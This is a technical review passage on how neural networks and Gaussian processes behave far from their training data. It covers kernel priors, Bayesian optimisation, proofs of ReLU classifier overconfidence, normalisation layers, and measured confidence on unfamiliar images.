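Exact inference is intractable for a finite network, so D'Angelo and Henning sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate algorithm for drawing from a posterior. They ran five parallel chains of 5,000 steps and kept 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the disagreement between the sampled networks resembled the standard deviation of the corresponding Gaussian process. This resemblance matters for the argument from kernels because real networks have finite width, but the comparison covers only small networks on two-dimensional problems.

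A harder dataset had 50 points in two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Only the RBF kernel and the RBF network gave high uncertainty in both places, so the ReLU networks can fail near the data as well as far from it.

D'Angelo and Henning explain the success of the RBF kernel by rewriting the posterior variance as

k(x∗, x∗) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x∗)k(x∗, xᵢ), where β(x∗) = (K + s²I)⁻¹k∗

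The first term is constant. The second resembles a kernel density estimate, which approximates a probability density by summing small bumps, one centred on each data point. So the posterior variance is, loosely, a constant minus the density p(x) of the training inputs. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only where there are data.

This description is nearly exact when the training inputs are several length-scales apart. K is then close to the identity matrix, so the subtracted term is approximately the sum of the squared covariances k(x∗, xᵢ)², divided by 1 + s². The square of an RBF kernel is another RBF kernel with length-scale ℓ/√2, so the sum is a density estimate up to a constant factor.

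The resemblance weakens when observations are close together. Ten observations at one input make the density estimate there ten times as high as one observation does. With s² = 0.01, the posterior variance there falls only from 0.0099 with one observation to 0.0010 with ten, since no amount of data can subtract more than the prior variance. The posterior variance depends more on whether there are data nearby than on how many. D'Angelo and Henning also state that the coefficients βᵢ are never negative, but this is not always true. With observations at 0 and 1, ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.01, the observation at 0 has a coefficient of −0.35 in the prediction at x = 2. These exceptions don't affect the behaviour far from all the data, where the subtracted term vanishes.

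The description fails for the ReLU kernel for two reasons. Its prior variance is not constant, so a low posterior variance may reflect a low prior variance. Its covariances are also not a decreasing function of distance, as D'Angelo and Henning found by plotting them against the distances between pairs of training points. The one-observation example shows both problems. At x = 0.1, where there are no data, the posterior variance is 0.0001, a hundredth of its value at the observed input. At x = 10, the observation still removes 99% of the prior variance, the same share as at x = 1.

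A second version of the two-cluster experiment used classification, with HMC on finite networks. The ReLU network had only five hidden units, the cosine network 100 and the RBF network 500. The sampled ReLU networks again disagreed little in some regions without training points, whereas the cosine and RBF networks behaved much as they had in regression. The density argument does not apply here because a classifier's posterior has no closed form.

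Uncertainty away from the data depends on the weight prior as well as the activation function. In another one-dimensional experiment, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two weight priors, one whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider and one whose variance does not. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it differed greatly. Some methods, such as the ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues, choose the weight prior so that the network approximates a given Gaussian process. These methods enforce the match only on a region that the modeller specifies in advance, while this section concerns inputs outside that region.

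### The same priors on images

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether the RBF prior's advantage in the plane extends to detecting unfamiliar images. They used SplitMNIST, which divides MNIST's handwritten digits into five pairs: 0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9. For each pair, they fitted an exact Gaussian process to 1,000 training images with labels −1 and 1, then checked whether its posterior standard deviation was higher for unfamiliar images than for test images of the same two digits. The unfamiliar images were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST.

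The table gives averages over the five pairs for networks with one hidden layer and for three RBF length-scales. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one.

| Prior | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
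| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine, weight variance 10 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| ReLU | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

The RBF prior did not beat the ReLU prior at detection. On the other digits, the differences between the better RBF settings and ReLU were far smaller than the standard deviation across digit pairs, which was about 0.06. On clothing, ReLU was slightly ahead. The stationary and nearly stationary priors had somewhat higher test accuracy, so there was no sign that they sacrificed accuracy for better uncertainty estimates.

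D'Angelo and Henning attribute the result to distances between raw pixels. With a short length-scale, even unseen images of the right digits fall outside the low-uncertainty regions around the training images, while with a long one, some images of clothing fall inside. No intermediate length-scale avoids both errors, because some images of clothing are closer to the training images than some test digits are. Brightness may also help the ReLU prior in this test. Images of clothing tend to have more bright pixels than digits, which gives them larger norms and so a larger prior variance.

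AUROC measures only how a model ranks images by uncertainty. A model can be more uncertain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones and still be much too certain about both, so this experiment cannot rule out that the ReLU prior is over-confident. But it does show that a stationary prior on pixels doesn't automatically improve detection.

Unfamiliar test sets also cover very few of the possible images. D'Angelo and Henning therefore propose the reverse check of generating inputs where the model's uncertainty is low and seeing whether they resemble the training data. Both priors do badly on SplitMNIST. In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the points of lowest uncertainty under the ReLU prior barely looked like digits. Under the RBF prior, the low-uncertainty regions are balls around the training images, which exclude real digits or include other images, depending on the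 length-scale.

### The cost of reverting

Far from the training data, a model that returns to its prior makes no use of those data, even when they contain a pattern that continues. D'Angelo and Henning's periodic data, 35 noisy observations from about two periods of a sine wave, show how much this can increase error. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.029 (± 0.016) for the RBF kernel and 0.014 (± 0.008) for the periodic exp-sine-squared kernel. The log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the probability density of the observed targets under the prior, was also higher for the periodic kernel, at −23.5 against −27.6.

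These figures understate the difference outside the training range, because D'Angelo and Henning test generalisation on data from the training distribution. Farther out, the RBF mean returns to zero, and its mean squared error against the sine wave approaches 0.5. The periodic model continues the wave, but it would do so with the same narrow error bars even if the true wave stopped at the edge of the data.

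PAC-Bayes bounds give an upper limit on a model's expected error on new data from the training distribution. They get tighter as the training error falls and the posterior stays close to the prior. A prior concentrated on the right kind of function achieves both, but it leaves little room for functions to disagree away from the data.

Multiplying the periodic kernel by an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 10 reduces this conflict. The product is still stationary, but its covariances decay to zero with distance. In the one-observation example, the predicted mean and variance at x = 3 are 0.97 and 0.05, so the model still uses the periodic pattern there. By x = 21 they are 0.13 and 0.98. The modeller can therefore use the length-scale to set how far from the data the model extrapolates the pattern.

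Another option is to change what the model reverts to. With a prior mean m(x) other than zero, the posterior mean becomes

m(x∗) + k∗ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

where the vector m holds the prior mean at the training inputs. The data now correct the prior mean, and far away the corrections vanish and the prediction returns to m(x∗). Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes*, used approximate physical models as prior means for three problems: the scattering of nucleons, the masses of nuclei and the behaviour of dense matter. For nuclear masses, for instance, a long-established formula for binding energy is a natural starting point. Compared with generic priors, theirs improved the predictions within the data, the calibration of the error bars and the extrapolation. The same RBF kernel can therefore extrapolate badly or well depending on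 the mean.

Non-stationary priors extrapolate better when the structure they extend beyond the training data matches the true function. The ReLU prior extrapolates in a straight line. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that a straight line cannot follow a function that curves beyond the training region. Polynomial and kernel regression can continue the curvature for some distance past the data.

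Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, call standard stationary kernels "poorly suited for extrapolation". Their main example is the learning curve, a record of a machine-learning model's performance during training, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. This pattern depends on position, so a stationary kernel cannot express it. Lin and colleagues estimate the prior mean and covariance from earlier datasets of the same kind, so the prior includes any non-stationarity in those datasets. On atmospheric climate data, the resulting model inferred the seasonal cycle and the upward trend, and its root-mean-square error was 21% lower than that of an expert-designed kernel.

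Lin and colleagues learn a prior from past datasets by estimating the covariance at a set of reference inputs and interpolating between them with a stationary base kernel. Far from the reference inputs, the interpolation weights approach zero, and in the simplest version the variance falls to the noise level, as it does under an envelope. To prevent this, they learn only the difference between the estimated covariance and the base kernel. As the weights approach zero, so does this difference, and the prior reverts to the base kernel with its full variance. The resulting prior is non-stationary where past datasets provide evidence and stationary elsewhere.

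### Evidence from Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a practical way to compare the two kinds of prior. It searches for the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the outcome of a laboratory experiment. A surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the function from the evaluations so far. An acquisition function then combines the predicted mean and variance to choose the next input.

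Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared Gaussian processes with a stationary Matérn kernel against several kinds of BNN. One was an infinitely wide ReLU network with three hidden layers, which is a Gaussian process with a fixed non-stationary kernel. In a one-dimensional example, the function varied much more between −2 and 2 than elsewhere. After 20 evaluations, the stationary model had missed the sudden change of scale and was stuck at a local maximum, while the infinitely wide network and a BNN sampled with HMC had found the global maximum.

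On standard test functions with few inputs, the infinitely wide network did slightly worse than the stationary model. Results on real-world problems were mixed. With many inputs, the network did clearly better. The log marginal likelihoods, estimated from 1,000 random points, followed a similar pattern. For a six-dimensional test function, they were −1,320 for the stationary model and −1,630 for the network. For a function with 400 inputs that was itself a random neural network, they were −48,711 for the stationary model and −2,737 for the network. A prior derived from neural networks has an obvious advantage on such functions, but it also did better on high-dimensional polynomials.

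Li and colleagues also built hybrids that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. A hybrid with the network's mean and the stationary model's uncertainty outperformed the ordinary stationary model on a diverse set of problems. They conclude that the networks often have better means and the stationary models better uncertainty estimates, much as the one-observation example would suggest. On their largest problem, setting more than 6,000 weights of a small image classifier, the network was better in both respects.

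Later work offers another explanation for why stationary models perform poorly in high dimensions. Two random points in a unit cube with D dimensions have an average squared distance of D/6. With 24 dimensions and ℓ = 0.5, a typical RBF covariance is exp(−8), or 0.0003. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that 5,000 evaluations in such a space were not enough to distinguish the model from one that treats all function values as independent. The model reverts to its prior in the gaps between observations and learns almost nothing about the function as a whole. They keep the stationary kernel but make the expected length-scale grow with √D, so typical covariances no longer shrink as dimensions are added.

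Li and colleagues used a length-scale prior with a mean of 0.5, regardless of the number of dimensions. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with length-scales scaled to the number of dimensions, running each method from 20 random starts on six problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. The stationary RBF model did at least as well as the infinitely wide network on all six, and sometimes considerably better. The six problems do not include those on which Li and colleagues found the largest gaps, so the network prior may still be preferable on those. But much of its apparent advantage probably came from a badly chosen length-scale in the stationary model rather than from stationarity itself.

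Growing variance can also bias a search toward the boundary of its region. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) prove that common acquisition functions always choose a boundary point under the linear kernel, whose prior variance, like the ReLU kernel's, increases with distance from the origin. On two of their benchmarks, the search evaluated almost only corners. Mapping the inputs onto a sphere before applying the kernel makes the prior variance constant, and with this change the linear model matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions.

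However, success at optimisation is only indirect evidence that a model predicts well. When the same researchers trained their models on 400 evenly spread points and tested them on 100 others, the RBF model was generally more accurate than either linear model. On points that the search had selected, all three were about equally accurate, perhaps because a search tends to stay close to the best inputs found so far, where a straight line is a good approximation.

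## Why a ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its data

A point-estimate classifier has no posterior variance, and its confidence depends only on the gaps between its logits. Hein and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, scaling up an input drives this confidence to 1 for almost every input direction.

### The proof

At a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its argument through, or off, and returns zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds them up. The logits are then an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

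f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row vₖ for each class. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. With N hidden units there are at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The argument also covers leaky ReLU, convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

Now follow the ray of points αx as α grows. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it later. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

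fₖ(αx) − fₗ(αx) = α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + aₖ − aₗ

If class k has the largest value of vₖ·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Its softmax probability is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum is over the other classes, so this probability tends to 1 as α grows.

For example, take a network with two inputs and three hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2), h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₂)

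and the logits f₁ = h₁ and f₂ = ½h₂ + h₃. On the ray through (1, 1), the pattern stops changing at α = 2, and from there on the gap is 1.5α + 1.

| α | f₁ | f₂ | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 99.91% |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 99.99999% |

The theorem is limited to "almost" every direction because two classes can tie. Along the ray through (4, −1), both logits equal 3α once α exceeds ½, so the confidence stays at 50%. Along the nearby ray through (4, −0.9), the logits differ by 0.2α, and the confidence passes 99% at α = 23.

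The theorem also assumes that no region's V has two identical rows, because the gap between two classes with identical rows stays constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The small network above violates it in the directions between (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), an eighth of the plane, where all three units eventually switch off. Both rows of V are then zero, and the confidence stays at 50%. Such regions matter much less in wide networks. If the hidden weights of a one-layer network come from a distribution symmetric about zero, all m units switch off along a given direction with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is below one in a billion for m = 30. Training can change this probability, but the condition seems weak for networks of realistic size.

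Temperature scaling, a common way to correct over-confidence, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the example's confidence at α = 10 falls to 83%, but at α = 100 it is again above 99.9999%. No fixed T can offset a gap between logits that grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the inputs far from the data have the highest confidence. Averaging over many sets of weights can reduce the problem when there are two classes, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes.

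An input can also be extreme in only one feature, like a medical record with one implausible measurement. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that the prediction approaches a fixed value as that feature grows, if V has no zero entries. In the example, raising x₁ from 1 to 10 while x₂ stays at 1 raises the confidence from 88.1% to 99.9%.

### The opposite result for RBF networks

Hein and colleagues contrast this with an RBF network that has one hidden unit centred on each training input xᵢ:

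fₖ(x) = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Let r_min be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σᵢ|cₖᵢ − cₗᵢ| over all pairs of classes. With C classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/C whenever

r_min² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Cε))

The result follows because each exponential is at most exp(−γ r_min²), so no two logits differ by more than A exp(−γ r_min²). The condition limits this difference to log(1 + Cε), so each probability lies between 1/(C(1 + Cε)) and (1 + Cε)/C.

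With γ = 1, A = 100, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the confidence is at most 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. Raising A to 10,000 increases this distance only to 3.4. The distance is from the nearest training input, not from the origin, so the theorem also covers gaps between groups of data.

The formula may still be of little use for images. With an RBF length-scale of 7 (γ = 1/98), the same settings require a distance of 26, close to the maximum of 28 between two MNIST images. The formula also has no output biases. If each class had one, the probabilities far from the data would approach fixed values set by the biases, and these values need not be uniform.

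### How soon the straight lines begin

A ReLU network has finitely many affine regions, so it eventually becomes affine along any ray, but this argument doesn't show how far out that happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this for regression using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights, training by very small gradient steps on the squared error is equivalent to kernel regression with the NTK. They prove that with one hidden layer, the slope along any ray converges to a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by an amount of order 1/t.

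In experiments on finite networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range. Linear fits to them had an R², the share of variance explained, above 0.99.

Sometimes a straight line is the correct extrapolation. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the network learns a linear target everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the inputs covered only some directions, and the networks extrapolated poorly on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

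A classifier's growing certainty can be correct for the same reason. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated two-class data in the plane, with class probabilities that depend only on the distance r from the origin. In one dataset, the true log-odds of class 1 are 2.08 − r/4, which is linear along every ray from the origin. The networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly in the tail of these data. In the other dataset, the log-odds include the term 2 log r, and the networks first underestimated and then overestimated the probability of class 1.

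A ReLU network can be certain and correct far from its data even when the evidence doesn't justify its certainty. The networks had no data at distances of 700 to 1,000, and the straight line could have been wrong there, but the ReLU-based methods still gave uncertainty estimates of approximately zero.

### Smooth and saturating activations

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) write that people often overstate the scope of such results. They note that Xu and colleagues describe what gradient descent converges to, whereas the argument from regions concerns what the architecture can represent. They also warn that a theorem about ReLU does not automatically extend to the smooth activations in current use.

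A simple bound extends the theorem of Hein and colleagues to GELU and SiLU networks. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, and SiLU never by more than 0.28. ReLU cannot increase the difference between two numbers, and the weights multiply that difference by fixed factors. The logits of a GELU or SiLU network therefore stay within a constant of those of the ReLU network with the same weights, at every input. If the gap between two logits grows without limit in the ReLU network, it also does so in the GELU or SiLU network.

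Measurements by Rocha and colleagues agree with this. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but their network of 64 units, trained on x² between −3 and 3, grew in both directions because some units had positive input weights and others had negative ones. Its outputs were about 1,180 at x = −200 and 1,100 at x = 200. Fourteen of 15 networks of various widths grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, so all its units switched off to the left and the output returned to a constant, as in the small example above.

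Sigmoid and tanh units level off, unlike ReLU units. Along a ray, each first-layer unit whose input keeps growing in magnitude approaches a constant, so the logits also approach constants and the confidence settles at some value below 1. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network, trained on the same task, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target was 9 at the edge of the data.

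Saturating units keep a classifier's confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, but the confidence can still level off at a high value. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 saturated tanh units, and the output weights of two classes differ by 0.1 for each unit. If all the contributions to the logit gap have the same sign, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. If their signs are random, a typical gap is 1, which gives a confidence of 73%.

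### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation has a similar effect. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so scaling up the input no longer scales up the features. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) notes that everything after such a layer stays bounded, so confidence cannot approach 1 in the limit. Batch normalisation does not bound the features, because at test time it normally uses means and standard deviations stored during training, which makes it an affine step.

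Normalising the features bounds the logits, but they can still be large. A vector of 128 normalised features has length √128, or about 11.3. If the output layer acts directly on this vector and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 11.3, which gives a confidence of 99.999%.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, examine the effect of training on infinitely wide regression networks, averaging the trained output over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, this average grows without limit for some training sets. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. They also show that the architecture alone does not fix the size of the bound, because weights that minimise the training loss can still produce arbitrarily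 large outputs.

Ziomek and colleagues trained finite networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. R² was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it. On proteins of the sizes seen in training, it was 0.60 with layer normalisation and 0.58 without. They point out that a bounded prediction is not always better, since some trends continue outside the training data.

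### Growing kernels and non-stationary kernels

The two theorems of Hein and colleagues resemble the earlier results for Gaussian processes, where the posterior mean grew linearly under the ReLU prior and returned to zero under the RBF prior. But the theorems involve no prior, and the resemblance does not prove that non-stationarity causes the growth. If the weight distribution of a finite ReLU network spread its bends evenly over a wide interval, the network's prior would look nearly stationary in the middle of that interval, but every function drawn from it would still be straight beyond the last bend.

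For regression in the infinite-width limit, the average output of a trained network equals a Gaussian-process posterior mean with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as its kernel. For ReLU networks without layer normalisation, the NTK grows with the length of the input. Layer normalisation keeps it bounded, but it is still non-stationary because it depends on the angle between inputs. Sigmoid networks also have non-stationary priors, but their logits stay bounded. The growth of the kernel therefore explains the growing outputs better than non-stationarity does.

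### Inputs that cannot grow

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, study unfamiliar images within the valid pixel range, where the theorem does not directly apply. They argue that plots of two-dimensional classifiers misrepresent this case. A deep network learns to extract the features that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar images often lack these features, so they produce weaker activations in the last hidden layer and smaller logit gaps. When softmax confidence failed to flag unfamiliar images, this was due less to extrapolation than to overlap between their features and those of the training images.

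Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed a similar tendency on eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the class proportions in the training set. Exceptions included inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network.

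These findings are compatible with the theorem. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length 1. In such a network, f(αx) = α·f(x), so doubling all of an image's pixel values would double its logits, even if the image is unfamiliar and its logits are small.

### Adding a class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues propose a repair for inputs that can grow. They add an extra class, meaning "none of the above", to the C original ones. Let G(x) be the vector of features in the last hidden layer. The logits of the original classes are linear in G(x), and the extra class has the logit

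f_{C+1}(x) = w·G(x)² + b

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w is positive. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow at most linearly. If at least one of them does grow, the extra logit grows quadratically and eventually overtakes all the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class then wins in almost every direction, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues. For networks in general, they prove only that the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1.

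How far from the data the extra class overtakes the others depends on its weights. In the earlier example, with b = −5 and equal weights for the three features, the extra class overtakes class 1 on the ray through (1, 1) at α = 6.3 if the weights are 0.1, but only at α = 43 if they are 0.01. With the smaller weights, the network would still assign class 1 a probability above 99% between about α = 4 and α = 40. To make the extra class overtake the others closer to the data, Rashid and colleagues train it on 300,000 assorted images as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

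The method was tested on random noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. With the detection threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of the far inputs on all five training datasets, while networks with the squared logit accepted none. Networks with an extra class that used an ordinary linear logit were erratic, accepting from 0% to 100%.

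On unfamiliar images within the pixel range, the squared logit made little difference compared with the linear one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the acceptance rate was 6.0% with the squared logit, 5.7% with the linear one and 51.1% for a standard network. Most of the gain therefore comes from training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, make the classifier return to uniform probabilities instead. A second network estimates the probability p that an input is familiar, and the final probability of class y is

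p·P(y | x, familiar) + (1 − p)/C

The second network's output weights are all forced to be negative. Its hidden ReLU units cannot output negative values, so they can only lower its score, and the larger their outputs grow, the closer p gets to zero. With ten classes, once p has fallen to 1%, the confidence is at most 10.9%, however certain the original classifier is.

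## Confidence measured on unfamiliar inputs

The theorem on ReLU classifiers guarantees that they become nearly certain somewhere along almost every ray from the origin, but not how far out this happens. Hein and colleagues measured the distance for four image classifiers. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST's digits, and larger ResNets on three sets of small colour photographs: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

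### Scaled noise

They generated images of uniform random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and looked for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply each image for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%. Over 10,000 images, the median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

The MNIST figure, α = 1.5, hardly takes the noise far. A noise image of 28 by 28 pixels has a Euclidean norm of about 16, so scaling it by 1.5 gives about 24, still below the 28 of an all-white image. The scaled image is invalid only because a third of its pixels exceed 1. The colour networks needed larger inputs. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, the scaled noise has nearly five times the norm of an all-white image.

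Hein and colleagues also clipped the scaled images back to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1. At α = 8.1, this sets about 88% of the values to 1, so the images are mostly white with coloured specks. On every dataset, the ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images. Networks can therefore be extremely confident on unfamiliar inputs even within the valid pixel range. But these images are unusual, and confidence is more moderate on other unfamiliar images.

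### Unfamiliar images

For unrelated images within the pixel range, researchers usually measure a network's mean confidence over a test set. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports this mean for ordinary LeNet and ResNet-18 networks, so its figures can be compared with the older ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Hein and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
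|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | its own test set | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | clothing | 65.4% | 58.8% |
| MNIST | handwritten letters | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| MNIST | smoothed noise | 46.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | its own test set | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothed noise | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | its own test set | 75.1% | 83.0% |
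| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 57.0% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | smoothed noise | 61.4% | 92.2% |

None of the CIFAR-10 network's ten classes fits a house number, so its confidence on images of house numbers should be near 10%. It was 80% in the older measurements and 84% in 2026, although the newer network had a lower error rate on the CIFAR-10 test set (5.8% against 8.9%). Over-confidence on unfamiliar images has therefore persisted in standard networks. High confidence is more justified when an unfamiliar image resembles a training class. A handwritten O looks like a zero, which may explain part of the digit network's confidence on letters.

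The figures for noise vary the most between the two studies. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast back to the full range. Tang and colleagues used a later recipe from the same line of work. Mean confidence on noise fell from 46% in the first study to 11% in the second for MNIST, and rose from 61% to 92% for CIFAR-100, while the figures for real images differed by less than ten percentage points. A single result on noise is therefore weak evidence of whether a network is over-confident.

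Averages also don't show the worst cases. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise confidence as much as possible. The resulting images still looked like noise, but mean confidence on them was 100.0% for all four ordinary networks.

In all but one row of the table, confidence was lower on unfamiliar inputs than on the network's own test set, so it carries some information about which inputs are unfamiliar, but often too little to detect them reliably. In the older study, a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of house-number images. Rounding can make the overlap worse. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) lists saturation among the failures of softmax confidence, where the largest probability comes out as exactly 1.0 for some training inputs and some unfamiliar ones. In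 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17, and confidence can no longer rank such inputs.

A larger network trained on more varied photographs was less confident on unfamiliar ones than a network trained on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Its mean confidence was 79.7% on ImageNet's test images and between 35.8% and 48.3% on five sets of other photographs. Confidence on the unfamiliar photographs was still far above the 0.1% of a uniform prediction, and a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet test images accepted between 53% and 72% of the unfamiliar ones. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is not quite fair, because a network with 1,000 classes, many of them similar, can easily split its probability among several wrong answers.

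For vision transformers, *In or Out?* (2023) reports detection rates rather than mean confidence. Its "unit tests" are sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black, plain grey or blobs, that any detector should reject. One large vision transformer, pretrained on the bigger ImageNet-21k collection, passed every test using softmax confidence alone, with false-positive rates of at most a few per cent. This is better than the ResNet figures would suggest, but it shows only that the synthetic images received lower confidence than familiar ones. The confidence could still have been much too high. Transformers also differ from ResNets in activation, normalisation and often training data, so we can't tell from this result which of these differences matters.

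### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence by changing the training rather than the architecture. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise images z and minimises

average cross-entropy on the training images + E[log maxₖ pₖ(z)]

where pₖ(z) is the probability of class k. The second term is lowest when all the classes have equal probability. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) replaces each noise image by the most confidently classified image that the training algorithm can find nearby, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Each search takes 40 gradient steps during training. In the tests of the finished networks, Hein and colleagues used 200 steps to make the search harder to withstand.

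The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Tested on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Both methods removed the confidence on ordinary noise, and ACET also removed most of it on altered noise. Neither raised the test error on CIFAR-10. Confidence also fell on images of house numbers, but not on images from CIFAR-100 or of classrooms, which look more like the training photographs.

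Even the benefit on house numbers may depend on the details of training. When Tang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the two methods, mean confidence on house numbers fell only from 84.2% to 71.6% with CEDA and to 82.2% with ACET. For CIFAR-100 networks, it rose from 48.3% to about 63% with either method. Their CEDA network for CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 60.5% on smoothed noise but 10.0% on uniform noise, so they probably trained it on a different kind of noise from the original. On ImageNet, neither method changed confidence on any of the five unfamiliar sets by more than about one percentage point.

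Scaling inputs far enough still made ACET networks over-confident on every dataset. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN and from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. For MNIST it rose to 3.0 × 10¹⁵, which is too large to matter in practice but still finite, as the theorem implies. Hein and colleagues do not report this test for CEDA, but the theorem also applies to CEDA networks because they have the same architecture.

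The results differ when the scaled noise is clipped to the pixel range. ACET reduced the share of clipped images with more than 95% confidence from nearly all to 0.0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for SVHN. On CIFAR-100, it therefore prevented confident predictions on clipped noise but did not make them any harder to produce with unbounded noise. A method can work within the pixel range and fail in the limit of large α, so success in one setting is not evidence of success in the other.

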